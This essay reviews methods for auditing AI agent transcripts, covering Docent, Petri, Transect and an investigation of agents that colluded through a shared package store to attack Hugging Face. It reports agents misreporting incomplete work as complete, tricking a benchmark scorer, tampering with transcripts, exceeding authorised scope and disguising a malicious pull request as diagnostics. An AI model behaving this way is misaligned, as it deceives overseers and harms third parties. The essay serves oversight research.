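Terminal-Bench tests how well agents carry out complex tasks on a command line. On its public leaderboard, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, below the 43.4% of its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, although both used the same scaffold. In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), the Docent team investigated why. When the team reran the benchmark, GPT-5.1 Codex again scored lower, by 11.4 percentage points compared with 6.5 on the leaderboard.

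Claude Code wrote a script that found every task on which one model had failed and the other had succeeded. It paired each failed run with a successful one by the other model, which gave more than 100 pairs. A language model then wrote a short paragraph explaining why each run had failed, and another step combined these paragraphs into a comparison of the two models. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing to it. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long processes such as training a model, installing large packages or cracking a password.

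The team then tested this explanation with queries. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. The system prompt contained no mention of a time limit. Transluce concluded that the drop "probably stems from timeout errors, not performance."

The logs show the timeout rates, the missing instruction, and what each agent was doing when its time ran out. The conclusion also claims that, with more time, GPT-5.1 Codex would have solved enough of the timed-out tasks to close the gap, but no runs with more time took place. The 7-point lead doesn't prove this claim, because a lead of that size could appear even if extra time would have made no difference.

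Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks once. The timeout rates below match the study, and the other numbers are invented. The newer model times out on every task where the older one does, and on 20 others.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 45 | 35 |
| Timed out | 29 | 49 |
| Failed for another reason | 26 | 16 |
| Solved, out of the 51 tasks where neither timed out | 31 (61%) | 35 (69%) |

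The newer model solves ten fewer tasks overall but leads by about 8 points on the 51 tasks where it didn't time out. Those figures would be the same even if it could never have solved any of the 49 tasks where it did. Leaving out the timeouts removes the newer model's most common kind of failure but keeps most of the older model's other failures in the comparison.

Transluce's explanation may well be right, and rerunning the timed-out tasks with a longer limit would test it directly. Transluce made a similar change in an earlier example, after Docent found that agents on InterCode, another benchmark, were calling software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which is much stronger evidence that the missing packages caused failures than cited passages could provide.

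The meaning of "performance" is also unclear. An agent that starts a very long installation without considering a quicker route has arguably made an engineering mistake as well. Whether the benchmark should penalise that mistake depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure speed, which readers cannot determine from a log.

### Checking agents' reports of their own work

An agent's closing report is a summary that auditors can check against its transcript. In April 2025, Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI reasoning model that claimed to have taken actions it had never taken. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that agents misreport their work. The paper also recounts OpenAI's explanation that graders in training had rewarded attempts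 that looked successful. OpenAI said it had reduced the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

Smyth and colleagues measured a similar fault in newer models. They asked agents to review collections of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, so the review was feasible. They also asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario and then compared each agent's tool calls with its final report.

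A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Software measured this from the transcript, including reads by sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.8 received the measurement and the agent's report, and judged whether the report disclosed any gaps in what the agent had read. Twelve models made 1,140 runs in total.

| Outcome of the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
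|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that more work remained.

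The three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, although OpenAI released them after its work on o3. This doesn't show that the earlier training failed. That training used impossible tasks, and it may not have carried over to these reviews, which were tedious but feasible.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six of the models to use sub-agents. Sub-agents helped the models cover more files, but when a review was still incomplete, the models did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

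These rates probably don't apply to agents' work in general. The benchmark has only five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues designed them to be demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* reports at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 annotated reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Both figures can be correct because the first includes small errors, such as an agent miscounting the items on a to-do list, while the second covers only cases with serious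 consequences or blatant misconduct, and only where the transcript alone could prove it.

Transluce found severe overselling in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff. The low rate could reflect different tasks, models or working habits, so it isn't evidence that the staff's agents were more honest.

### What a citation leaves open

A citation proves that a passage exists, but the reader still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. Agents in two sessions gave false assurances for which they could have cited genuine passages. In one SWE-chat session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was for an older version of the software, and the new version had not started. In another session, an agent assured the user that a plugin would start normally because it had passed a test. The test had used a stand-in for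 the actual services, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

The researchers behind these examples also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record. It looks for the kinds of mistake they had seen, including evidence that belongs to a different version or file. According to human labels, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, and it found 87% of all unfaithful claims. When given only a one-sentence request, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. Such a checker might also help with auditors' summaries, but the researchers tested it only on coding agents' reports.

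A passage can support a claim without being typical of the other runs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which concerns misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, describes a test in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing, or not at all. Once the evaluator removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Citations to the winning runs would have been accurate, but they would not have shown that the results were selected. In Docent, an auditor can guard against this by checking the full results table to see how many runs share the cited behaviour.

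Evidence against a claim may also appear elsewhere in the same transcript. In its study of real sessions, Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge each transcript, then gave every case it rated severe to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. This should remove some false alarms but not recover severe cases that the first judge missed.

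Claims about what an agent did not do are the hardest to cite. No single passage proves that an agent never ran the tests, so a checker has to search the whole transcript. Transluce found misleading omissions difficult to detect for this reason. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem by using software to check every tool call for text from each file. That works well for files but less well for a vague duty such as testing the code properly.

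Requiring a passage for every claim also causes errors. In one case, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command had run successfully and normally creates that file.

### Quotations before scores in Petri

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, also links its judgements to passages. An auditor model tests the target model in simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores each transcript on 36 default measures, such as deception of the user. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

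In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the judge first extracts important moments and quotations from the transcript, then uses them to write its summary and justify its scores. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details this way than when it summarised directly, but called this a qualitative observation and gave no figure. Extracting quotations first also makes it harder for the judge to settle on a verdict and then look for support. However, a moment that the judge fails to extract is unlikely to appear in the summary.

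Even with quotations, the judge sometimes misapplied its rubric. Against explicit instructions, it would mark a transcript as misaligned because the transcript contained something else worth noting. Adding broader measures, such as "warrants attention", sometimes helped by giving the judge another place to record such things. Anthropic also compared five models as judges and found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own developer. It advises users to calibrate the judge on a small set of human-reviewed transcripts before running it on a larger set.

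## How Transect turns one very long run into a timeline

Docent and Petri mainly help auditors who have many transcripts. On 7 October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) released Transect, an open-source extension of Inspect Scout that turns a single very long run into an interactive timeline. AISI's announcement, *Transect* (2026), warns that the models that label the transcript can be wrong or misleading. Reviewers therefore need to see the passages behind a label and how the analysis produced it.

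### The analyst's choices

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) raises a concern about how much freedom an analyst has when a model reads the log. The analyst chooses the model, writes the rubric, decides whether to judge single tool calls or longer stretches, and picks the statistics to run on the labels. Two analysts can make different but reasonable choices and end up with different accounts of the same run. Three judge models, two rubrics, two units of analysis and two ways of combining the answers already give 24 possible analyses.

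Statisticians call these choices researcher degrees of freedom and have studied them mostly in ordinary data analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) recounts a case in which researchers worked from the same data, but those against immigration tended to conclude that it reduces public support for the welfare state, while those in favour tended to conclude the opposite. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied the model and the framing of the prompt, and found that independent runs by AI analysts often disagreed about whether the data supported a hypothesis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found differences even between runs with identical settings. These studies did not look at transcript reading, but an analyst who labels a transcript makes similar choices and seldom has a correct answer to check against.

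Transect records the choices but doesn't limit them. An analyst could still try all 24 analyses and publish the most striking one, with a complete record of how that one worked. The usual remedies are to commit to an analysis before seeing any results, or to run many reasonable versions and report how much they differ. Transect doesn't require either, though a saved configuration makes both easier.

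### From transcript to timeline

The analyst first writes a configuration, called a Spec, for a whole family of evaluations, such as AI research tasks. The Spec can contain background on the task, a vocabulary of activities with definitions, and categories for sub-agents. The analyst chooses the judge models separately, so they can use the same vocabulary with a different judge.

If the agent attempted the task several times, the analyst also chooses which attempts to analyse. By default, Transect takes the earliest successful one, but an auditor looking for misconduct should override this setting.

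Transect then numbers the agent's outputs and uses these numbers, called turns, as the horizontal axis of the timeline. Turns give the order of events but not their timing, so two neighbouring turns may be seconds or hours apart.

Two kinds of scanner fill in the timeline. Structural scanners extract facts already in the log, such as the tokens used in each turn, the messages from human operators, and the points where compaction replaced older messages with a summary. Judged scanners use a model to label what the agent was doing.

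For each turn, the built-in phase scanner makes a digest with up to 300 characters of the agent's message, up to 300 of its reasoning, and the names of the tools it called. The judge reads these digests, 40 at a time, instead of the whole transcript. It proposes where each phase begins and ends, and labels each phase. Transect then joins neighbouring phases with the same label. Some turns receive a label although no judge assessed their content, and the tables record which ones.

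A separate scanner usually labels each sub-agent based on the instructions it received. A sub-agent told to survey the literature therefore counts as literature work even if it spent its whole run fixing software.

The finished report lines up the phases with token use, sub-agent activity and recorded events. As with Docent's citations, a reader can go from a label to the turns behind it. A model also writes a headline and a short summary for each phase, using only some of the digests. The agreement scores in the report apply to the labels and don't measure the accuracy of the headlines and summaries.

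### A research task of almost 13 million tokens

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on one run of a research task from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents in that study received the central questions of unpublished papers and wrote manuscripts, which the papers' authors graded. The question in this run concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, which can lose accuracy without warning when new data differs from the examples they were trained on. The agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when a change in the data harmed accuracy and ignore harmless changes.

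The agent was Claude Opus 4.7, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Its main agent produced 580 outputs, made 554 tool calls and started sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from human operators and went through eight compactions. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work.

Pilditch and colleagues used two custom scanners instead of the built-in phase scanner. One had a list of ten general research activities, such as hypothesising, debugging and writing up, and the other had a list specific to this task. The judge read the full text of each output by the main agent, with up to three outputs on either side, and chose one label from each list. This is much more than the digests contain, so the results don't show how well the built-in scanner would have done.

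Using the task-specific list, Transect divided the run into 129 phases. The run began with a long setup, in which the operators mostly helped the agent get permissions for its tools. The agent then did much of its reading of earlier research. In the middle of the run, it alternated between building a benchmark, evaluating models and trying to disprove its own claims. It spent the last part drafting and reviewing the manuscript, using sub-agents to write, check citations and act as reviewers.

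The token counts show how much of the effort went into that last part.

| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing its own manuscript | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Developing ideas for a solution | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 1.6 million | 11% |

These figures add up to 14.5 million because they use a measure that also counts new text the agents read. The sub-agents' tokens count towards whatever activity the main agent was doing when it started them.

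The large share devoted to reviewing may reflect the task more than the agent's preferences, because the instructions required a manuscript that the agent had reviewed and judged worthy of a conference. Pilditch and colleagues also suggest that the scaffold may have supported scientific work poorly, or that some of the scientific reasoning does not appear in the transcript.

A scanner written to find out how the sub-agents worked together matched each read of a shared file with an earlier write by another session. It found 922 such cases across 131 sessions, two thirds of them in the manuscript's folder. In one, a sub-agent told to fix five major and four minor problems opened the review that listed them. The match proves that the sub-agent opened the file, but only its later edits would show whether it fixed anything. Rules and a judge model together could assign a purpose to only 364 of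 the 922 cases, leaving 558 unclear.

Readers can also see connections in the timeline that aren't there. A new phase began within ten steps of 28 of the 57 operator messages, but this doesn't show that the operators often redirected the agent. The run had 129 phases in 580 outputs, so a new phase began every four or five outputs on average. If the phases had been equally long, one would have begun within ten steps of every message. Pilditch and colleagues present the figure as a raw count and make no claim about cause.

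### Whether the agent stopped having ideas

The scanner labelled only two of the 580 outputs as hypothesising, compared with 56 as reflecting and 27 as interpreting evidence. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a sustained stage of hypothesis generation. They caution that the scanner may have missed some hypothesising, and that a missing label is only weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

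Their description of the two outputs suggests that the scanner missed some hypothesising. In both, the main agent planned to derive theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed. The vocabulary defines hypothesising as proposing a new mechanism, approach or explanation, so proposing that detector should have counted too. The proposal may have appeared in an output that the judge labelled as something else, in a sub-agent's work, or in reasoning that the transcript doesn't include.

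Such misses are likely because each output gets only one label. Suppose the agent writes that its detector fails because it uses only the model's confidence, suggests a different signal, and starts an experiment to test it. That output combines interpreting evidence, hypothesising and research engineering. If the run contained 30 outputs like this and the judge labelled them all as engineering, the timeline would still show only two cases of hypothesising.

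The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, although sub-agents did most of the work. In both outputs labelled as hypothesising, the main agent delegated the theoretical work to a sub-agent. Any ideas the sub-agent produced would not have been counted.

Even a correct count would be hard to interpret without a comparison. A good researcher may form a hypothesis in an afternoon and spend months testing it, so hypothesising could be a small share of an excellent project. The demonstration includes no labelled run of successful research to compare with this one, but the agent's references can be compared with those in a paper that human researchers wrote on the same question. Public registries confirmed 20 of the agent's 46 references, and another eight had matching titles. In the human paper, 60 of the 69 references were confirmed and another five had matching titles. An unconfirmed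 reference isn't necessarily invented, but a reviewer would have more to check in the agent's manuscript.

Kirgis and colleagues provide some outside evidence about the hypotheses. They gave the same research question to Claude Opus 4.8, apparently in a different run, since that agent's manuscript had 36 references. Researchers who wrote the human paper found the agent's initial hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches. The agent considered six approaches in the first 14 hours and rejected them all after tests that Kirgis and colleagues judged too weak. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

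If the Opus 4.7 run went the same way, Pilditch and colleagues are right that it had no sustained stage of hypothesis generation, but it would be wrong to shorten their finding to "the agent had almost no ideas". The two runs could have differed, though. The two studies also share several authors, including Pilditch and Voudouris, so they are not fully independent.

Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have noticed failures more readily when they expected them. They could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed too early to one line of thought. Better labels might not settle that disagreement, because it is about how to explain the behaviour.

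### How far other choices could change the account

The judge in the demonstration was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent. It labelled every output five times, and Transect used the most common label. All five labels were the same for 474 outputs (81.7%) under the general vocabulary and for 476 (82.1%) under the task-specific one.

These figures measure consistency. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with human labels, so the scanner's precision and recall are unknown. A judge that misapplies a definition can make the same mistake five times and appear perfectly reliable. Transect can also combine answers from several models, which might have exposed mistakes specific to Opus 4.7, but they did not use this option in the demonstration.

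The judge was comparatively inconsistent on reflecting and interpreting evidence, which are also the activities most easily confused with hypothesising. If a tenth of the 83 outputs with these two labels were hypothesising, the hypothesising count would rise from two to about ten, which is still only 1.7% of the run. If all 83 were, the share would be about 15%, which would change the finding substantially.

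A vocabulary with broader categories could change the timeline without changing any individual judgement. For example, if an analyst combined hypothesising, literature work and experiment design into a single category called "developing the research", the timeline would show a larger and probably longer stage of scientific thinking. Pilditch and colleagues recommend fixing the vocabulary before comparing runs, and testing it on held-out transcripts.

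Phase boundaries matter more with the built-in scanner. By default, a second model call reviews any phase of one or two turns that falls between two phases sharing a different label, and may relabel it. When a brief idea phase interrupts a long stretch of engineering, the review might correct a mistake or remove one of the few signs that the agent had an idea. The reviewing model is also given the earlier label, so its agreement isn't an independent check.

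Transect can test whether the judge relies on category names instead of their definitions. It replaces names such as "Hypothesising" with neutral codes, and the analyst compares the labels the judge then assigns with its earlier ones. Pilditch and colleagues report no result from this test for the demonstration.

The most useful check would be to have people label the outputs and compare their labels with the scanner's. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documents a built-in way to make this comparison. At two minutes per output, one person could label all 580 in under 20 hours. Having several people label the same outputs would also show how often humans disagree about what counts as a hypothesis. The comparison would measure the scanner's accuracy on the main agent's outputs, but the sub-agents' work would take much longer to label.

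### What it takes to repeat the analysis

Another analyst can repeat the work only if the first one keeps enough of it. Pilditch and colleagues list the following:

- the source transcripts
- the task and attempts selected for analysis
- the Spec, with its vocabulary and task context
- the judge models and their settings
- the code for any custom scanners or parts of the report
- the stored results
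- the versions of the software and models, where available, including any local changes to the code

A second analyst can rebuild the tables and the report from the stored results without calling a model. The labels will be the same, so the second analyst can check the first analyst's calculations and trace labels back to their source. The second analyst also needs the transcripts, because without them the report has no excerpts to check the labels against.

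Running the judges again tests whether the labels are stable, since they may change even when every setting is the same. Labels may also match only because the software saved a judge's earlier answers and reused them for the same requests. An analyst who wants fresh judgements has to start with no saved answers and confirm that the judges ran again.

Outsiders may not have the transcripts. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues were withholding detailed logs for one of their two research questions because the human paper on it was still unpublished. These were the logs for the table-data task, since the other question, about the personalities of language models, already had a public paper. If the same restriction applies to the run in the demonstration, outsiders can read the finding but can't check the labels behind it.

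Both ways of repeating the analysis start from the same finished transcript, and a new run of the agent could go quite differently. Repeating the analysis therefore can't establish whether Opus 4.7 usually produces few hypotheses. That would require more runs of the agent. Repetition also can't recover events missing from the log. If a tool failed and the scaffold didn't log the failure, every analyst would have to explain the agent's next steps without knowing about it.

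## Investigating the Hugging Face attack with AI-written summaries

Transect's demonstration covered one run of almost 13 million tokens. The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. They had AI agents do most of the reading, and they acknowledge the agents' mistakes in their report.

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. In this benchmark, each agent has to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability, which the benchmark's creators estimate is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, largely to look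 for ways to trick the benchmark's scorer, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face's systems. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them on a contract. They examined which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. At OpenAI's request, they also considered whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

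OpenAI planned one two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice in August. They worked at its offices and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They received transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. The message board contained another 1.2 million entries, but these made up just over 70,000 distinct messages and files, because the agents had split most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

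GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. An investigator would give an analysis agent a question, and the agent would often start sub-agents, which could start more of their own. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the work at first, until the company let the investigators use the model without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them free API credits. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

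Much of this came from twelve scanners that the investigators ran over all the transcripts. For each scanner, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript one context window at a time, looking for a single behaviour such as deceiving people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked at some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most notable anecdotes. The investigators read these write-ups and some of the transcript passages they were based on. They didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the scanners.

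Wijk and colleagues argue that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A rough calculation supports them. If a token is three quarters of a word, a transcript of one million tokens takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, and many of the actual transcripts were several times longer.

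So even with a few extra weeks, three people could not have done the reading themselves. They could have done more checking, which the investigators believe was needed. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

### One finding from transcript to reader

During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request (a proposed code change) in a private Hugging Face repository. The change was malicious, but the agent titled it "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as temporary network diagnostics.

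An analysis agent read the transcript and wrote up the incident, but it did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call its account substantially misleading. They had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. It pointed out that the attacking agent had obtained approval from the message board (given by other agents) and that the repository's owner might have approved as well.

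The investigators rejected both accounts. They list the pull request among the strongest known examples of agents trying to avoid detection by people. They quote its title, its description and the message attached to the code, and write that all three seemed chosen to look innocuous.

OpenAI then reviewed the draft and had the right to remove anything not already public. The published passage quotes the misleading labels but none of the agent's reasoning while writing them. Readers can therefore see that the labels were misleading, but must trust the investigators' judgement about why the agent chose them. They may also miss how the summaries understated the incident's seriousness, because the investigators explain that in a note almost 40 pages earlier.

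The correction depended on people noticing that the first account was wrong. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that for a number of anecdotes they had not read enough of the transcript to verify the story, so the published versions largely repeat an analysis agent's account.

### Raw, paraphrased and redacted text

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, citing its intellectual property, so they paraphrased others. Curly brackets mark a paraphrase, and angle brackets inside it mark words whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. Square brackets show where they replaced or removed something, such as the size of an agent's remaining budget. They also added the bold type in the quotations.

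A reader who knows these marks can judge how far to rely on a quotation. One agent's discovery of the message board appears in its own words, beginning "OH MY GOD!" In the paraphrase of a similar discovery, the word "Excitement" in square brackets replaces whatever the agent wrote. The paraphrase is enough to show that the agent had found the board, but it would be poor evidence for anything that depends on exact wording, such as whether an agent was considering an action or had decided on it.

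The words in angle brackets are sometimes the most important part of a passage. In one paraphrase, an agent celebrates being able to intercept a command, and the bracketed words are the investigators' best guess at which command it meant. The investigators add in a note that it may have meant something else, which would imply a different plan. They were so unsure what another passage meant that they left out the paraphrase to avoid seeming more precise than they could be.

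Some of the uncertainty arose because the investigators wrote parts of the report away from OpenAI's offices, without access to the transcripts. They lost track of which agent had written one passage they paraphrase. They rejoined a message that their analysis had split in two, and are not certain they did so correctly. An agent agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own run, but the analysis agent had not made clear whether the experiment went ahead. Linking each claim to its source passage, as Docent does, would have helped only while the investigators had access to the transcripts.

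Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they point out, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." There may still be unmarked redactions that the investigators considered unimportant. The statement also covers only information that OpenAI removed from the report, not anything it left out of the data it supplied. OpenAI separately attested that the transcripts in that data were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

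The statement does not cover changes of wording either. In response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts, the investigators made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Softening an adjective removes no information, so the statement could still be true however much such a change affected a reader's impression.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a nearly identical statement. In both reports, the assurance is only as good as the assessors' judgement of what is important, because readers can't see the removed text.

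When the investigators do mark a redaction, they often describe its effect. For example, a chart shows when the agents' computing environments reset, but OpenAI removed the method and the absolute counts. The investigators add that they may have rounded the counts in a way they deliberately do not explain. Readers can see that the resets came in waves, but can't work out how many there were.

### Errors in the analysis

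An analysis agent missed a large amount of data while making an early draft of one chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators also had an agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

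The scanners varied in quality too. The one that looked for agents considering whether to alert a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine, a precision of 30% to 60%. The investigators could check ten hits more easily than they could check recall, but their finding that agents very rarely thought of alerting anyone depends on recall. If the scanner found only half of the genuine cases, there were six to twelve, still very few among 1,300 transcripts. The finding would be wrong only if the scanner had missed nearly all of them.

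Other results depended more on how the scanner worked. In the published count, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, to sort messages into 56 kinds of work, which they then grouped into broader categories. The model was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts, so the investigators merged the two and gave up that detail.

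If 60 of 100 messages concern the scorer and 40 concern transcripts, and the model puts 30% of each in the wrong category, it would report 54 and 46. The total of 100 is correct, but most of the difference between the categories is hidden. Merging the categories keeps the reliable total, but an auditor can't tell from the merged category how much of the agents' effort went into falsifying records.

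The investigators made this classification at the last minute and did not check exactly what context GPT-5.6 Terra received with each message. The charts that use it are best read as showing which kinds of work grew or shrank over the week, because small differences between categories could easily be errors.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face had inferred that the attack was an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer by an unintended route, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

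The investigators had analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. These counts are too close to establish which aim came first. When each agent was given one primary motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

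That ranking is an AI model's interpretation of other models' reasoning, and the investigators had no time to inspect it carefully. They also believe the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript for the solution in it or for what it revealed about scoring.

The investigators' conclusion is more likely than Hugging Face's, given what the agents already knew. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way, and information about the scorer might have helped them pass off an answer as legitimate. This argument supports the conclusion better than the motive labels do, and does not depend on them.

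### Summaries that took the agent's side

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, as in the pull request example. A transcript is full of the agent's own reasons for its actions, and a summary that follows it closely can easily present those reasons as facts. The investigators worried that the anecdotes would make the agents' deception look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was.

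A charitable reading can also be correct. In one passage, an agent considered loading some code differently because that would be "less suspicious". The investigators list this as a possible attempt to avoid detection by people. An analysis agent had argued that the surrounding text was about automated software that rejects suspicious-looking content, not people. The investigators included that objection in a note, so readers can see both interpretations, but they would need the transcript to choose between them.

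Charitable summaries would tend to hide deception, so this bias casts the most doubt on the finding that agents only rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by humans. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that such reasoning was rare, and the company's monitoring for severe deception, which was still under way, had found nothing notable by then. But the investigators warn that their scans could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

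The bias gives less reason to doubt findings that reflect badly on the agents. One such finding is that agents wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. If the summaries described the agents too favourably, their actual conduct would be at least as bad as described.

An analysis agent that picked up the excited tone of the transcripts could instead have overstated what the agents achieved through teamwork. According to the report, the agents together reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But the investigators can't tell how hard some of those milestones were without further experiments.

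### Whether the analysis model could have lied

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where instances of it worked with other agents on activity they knew was unwanted. Wijk and colleagues therefore say they cannot rule out that their analysis agents deliberately misled them. Reading the transcripts might have made this more likely, since they contain many examples of agents colluding.

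The investigators noticed no case of an analysis agent deliberately misleading them. For example, they found no evidence that either analysis agent had intentionally understated the deception in the pull request case. But they are not confident that they would have detected a lie. An agent that wanted to protect others could simply leave a passage out of its write-up or give it a low rating, without inventing anything, and the investigators would probably never open that passage.

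Honest mistakes are easier to guard against than deliberate deception. If analysis agents make mistakes at random, a second agent will often disagree with the first, and a person can investigate. But two instances of the same model may share both a bias and a reason to deceive. When the second analysis agent reviewed the pull request, its account was even more lenient than the first agent's.

A model from another developer would have been a better check, though still an imperfect one. Anthropic's tests of Petri found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own developer, and CAISI used three different models to search for cheating. The only models the investigators name are OpenAI's, and they do not say whether OpenAI would have allowed others. It might have been hard to arrange to send such confidential transcripts to a competitor's model.

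### What the checks could catch

Wijk and colleagues read many of the message-board entries themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts. Reading a passage can expose an invented quotation or a misreading. But analysis agents had picked out most of the passages they read, and reading those cannot reveal what the agents overlooked. The investigators also read some parts chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers suggested. Messages and reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the analysis agents' reports were often confusing and did not always highlight the main findings.

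The investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete without relying on an analysis agent's choice of highlights. During the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent behind only three of those, so important transcripts were evidently missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

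The investigators were at first unsure whether a name on the message board always belonged to the same agent. Tracing messages through the larger set of transcripts convinced them that it usually did. But an analysis agent did the searching, so the results depended on how thorough it was. A more detailed search by OpenAI identified who wrote six of the fifteen messages, whereas the first search had identified three. Identifying who wrote a message also does not establish what the message meant.

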